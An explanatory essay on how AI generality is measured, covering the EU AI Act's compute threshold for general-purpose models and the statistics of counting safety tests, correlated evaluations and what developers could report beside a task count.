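The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models". The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires "significant generality" and the ability to competently perform a "wide range of distinct tasks", but it doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or what makes them distinct. Amendments in July 2026 left the wording unchanged, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

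The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the definition without a precise list of tasks, which the Commission considers infeasible because these models vary so much in their abilities and uses. The indicator is instead that a model was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

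The Commission chose training compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission set the threshold at roughly what developers usually spend on training a one-billion-parameter model with plenty of data. Such a model would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Gato's training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations by the same estimate, so a model trained on hundreds of tasks can fall well below the threshold.

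The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" and allow exceptions in both directions. A model trained only to transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well, even if its training used ten times the threshold compute. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold counts because it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The developer of a model that transcribes 100 languages might claim that it does 100 tasks, but the Commission would probably still consider them a narrow set, because its own example treats transcription as narrow.

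Compute is a reasonable trigger for legal duties because a developer can calculate it without first deciding what counts as a task. But it has the same weakness as the number of training tasks as a measure of generality, because it measures what went into the model and not what the model can do. The European Commission may later use benchmarks too, and would then need to check how much they overlap as well as how many a model passes.

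### Counting safety tests

An agent that passes many safety tests may have behaved safely in only a few kinds of situation. Suppose it passes 100 tests. If they were independent samples of the situations it will meet in use, we could be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 3% of them, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But suppose the tests are 20 rewordings of each of five situations, and the agent always treats rewordings alike. Then the 100 passes are only as informative as five, and by the same calculation the failure rate could be as high as about 45%.

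Adding tests on more subjects may not solve this problem, since coding problems that used seven libraries were hardly more varied than those that used one. Varying the agent's tools and the length of its tasks would probably help more, as with safety training.

Safety evaluations may overlap much less than the subjects in MMLU-Pro. The average rank correlation between OpenAI's alignment evaluations was only 0.107. If every pair of 20 evaluations had that correlation, their effective dimensionality would be about 16. Some of this variety could be noise, since unreliable tests also correlate weakly. To the extent that it is real, leaving out one evaluation could leave a whole kind of failure untested, whereas leaving out one MMLU-Pro subject would lose very little.

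None of Sha and Zhao's 22 benchmarks is mainly a safety test, and Wang's 12-benchmark suite has no safety benchmarks, so their figures may not carry over to safety. Effective dimensionality would also be a bad guide to which safety tests to drop. A test that every current model passes does not increase effective dimensionality, but a developer should keep it because the next update might cause a failure.

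### What to report beside a count

A developer who reports a task count can also report how far the agent scores above or below a specialist on each task, along with the specialist's size, data and compute. This would reveal negative transfer that a pass mark hides. Training hundreds of specialists may cost too much, but the developer could train them for a random sample of tasks and for every task where failure would be especially harmful.

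Evaluations should report an agent's worst tasks separately, since an average can hide them. The model with the best average on the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 441st out of 4,576 in mathematics. However, the lowest of many scores is usually low partly by chance. If an agent's true success rate is 80% on each of 100 tasks, and each test has 100 questions, its lowest score will typically be about 70%. Retesting the agent on its worst tasks with new questions helps distinguish real weaknesses from bad luck.

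The report should also include held-out tasks, ideally ones that someone outside the company chose after training ended. The agent's score without any examples shows how far its existing skills extend, and its improvement after ten or 100 examples shows how quickly it learns. Comparing the agent with an untrained network given the same examples would show whether broad training helped. Broad training doesn't always help, as the experiment with Gato and Atari boxing showed.
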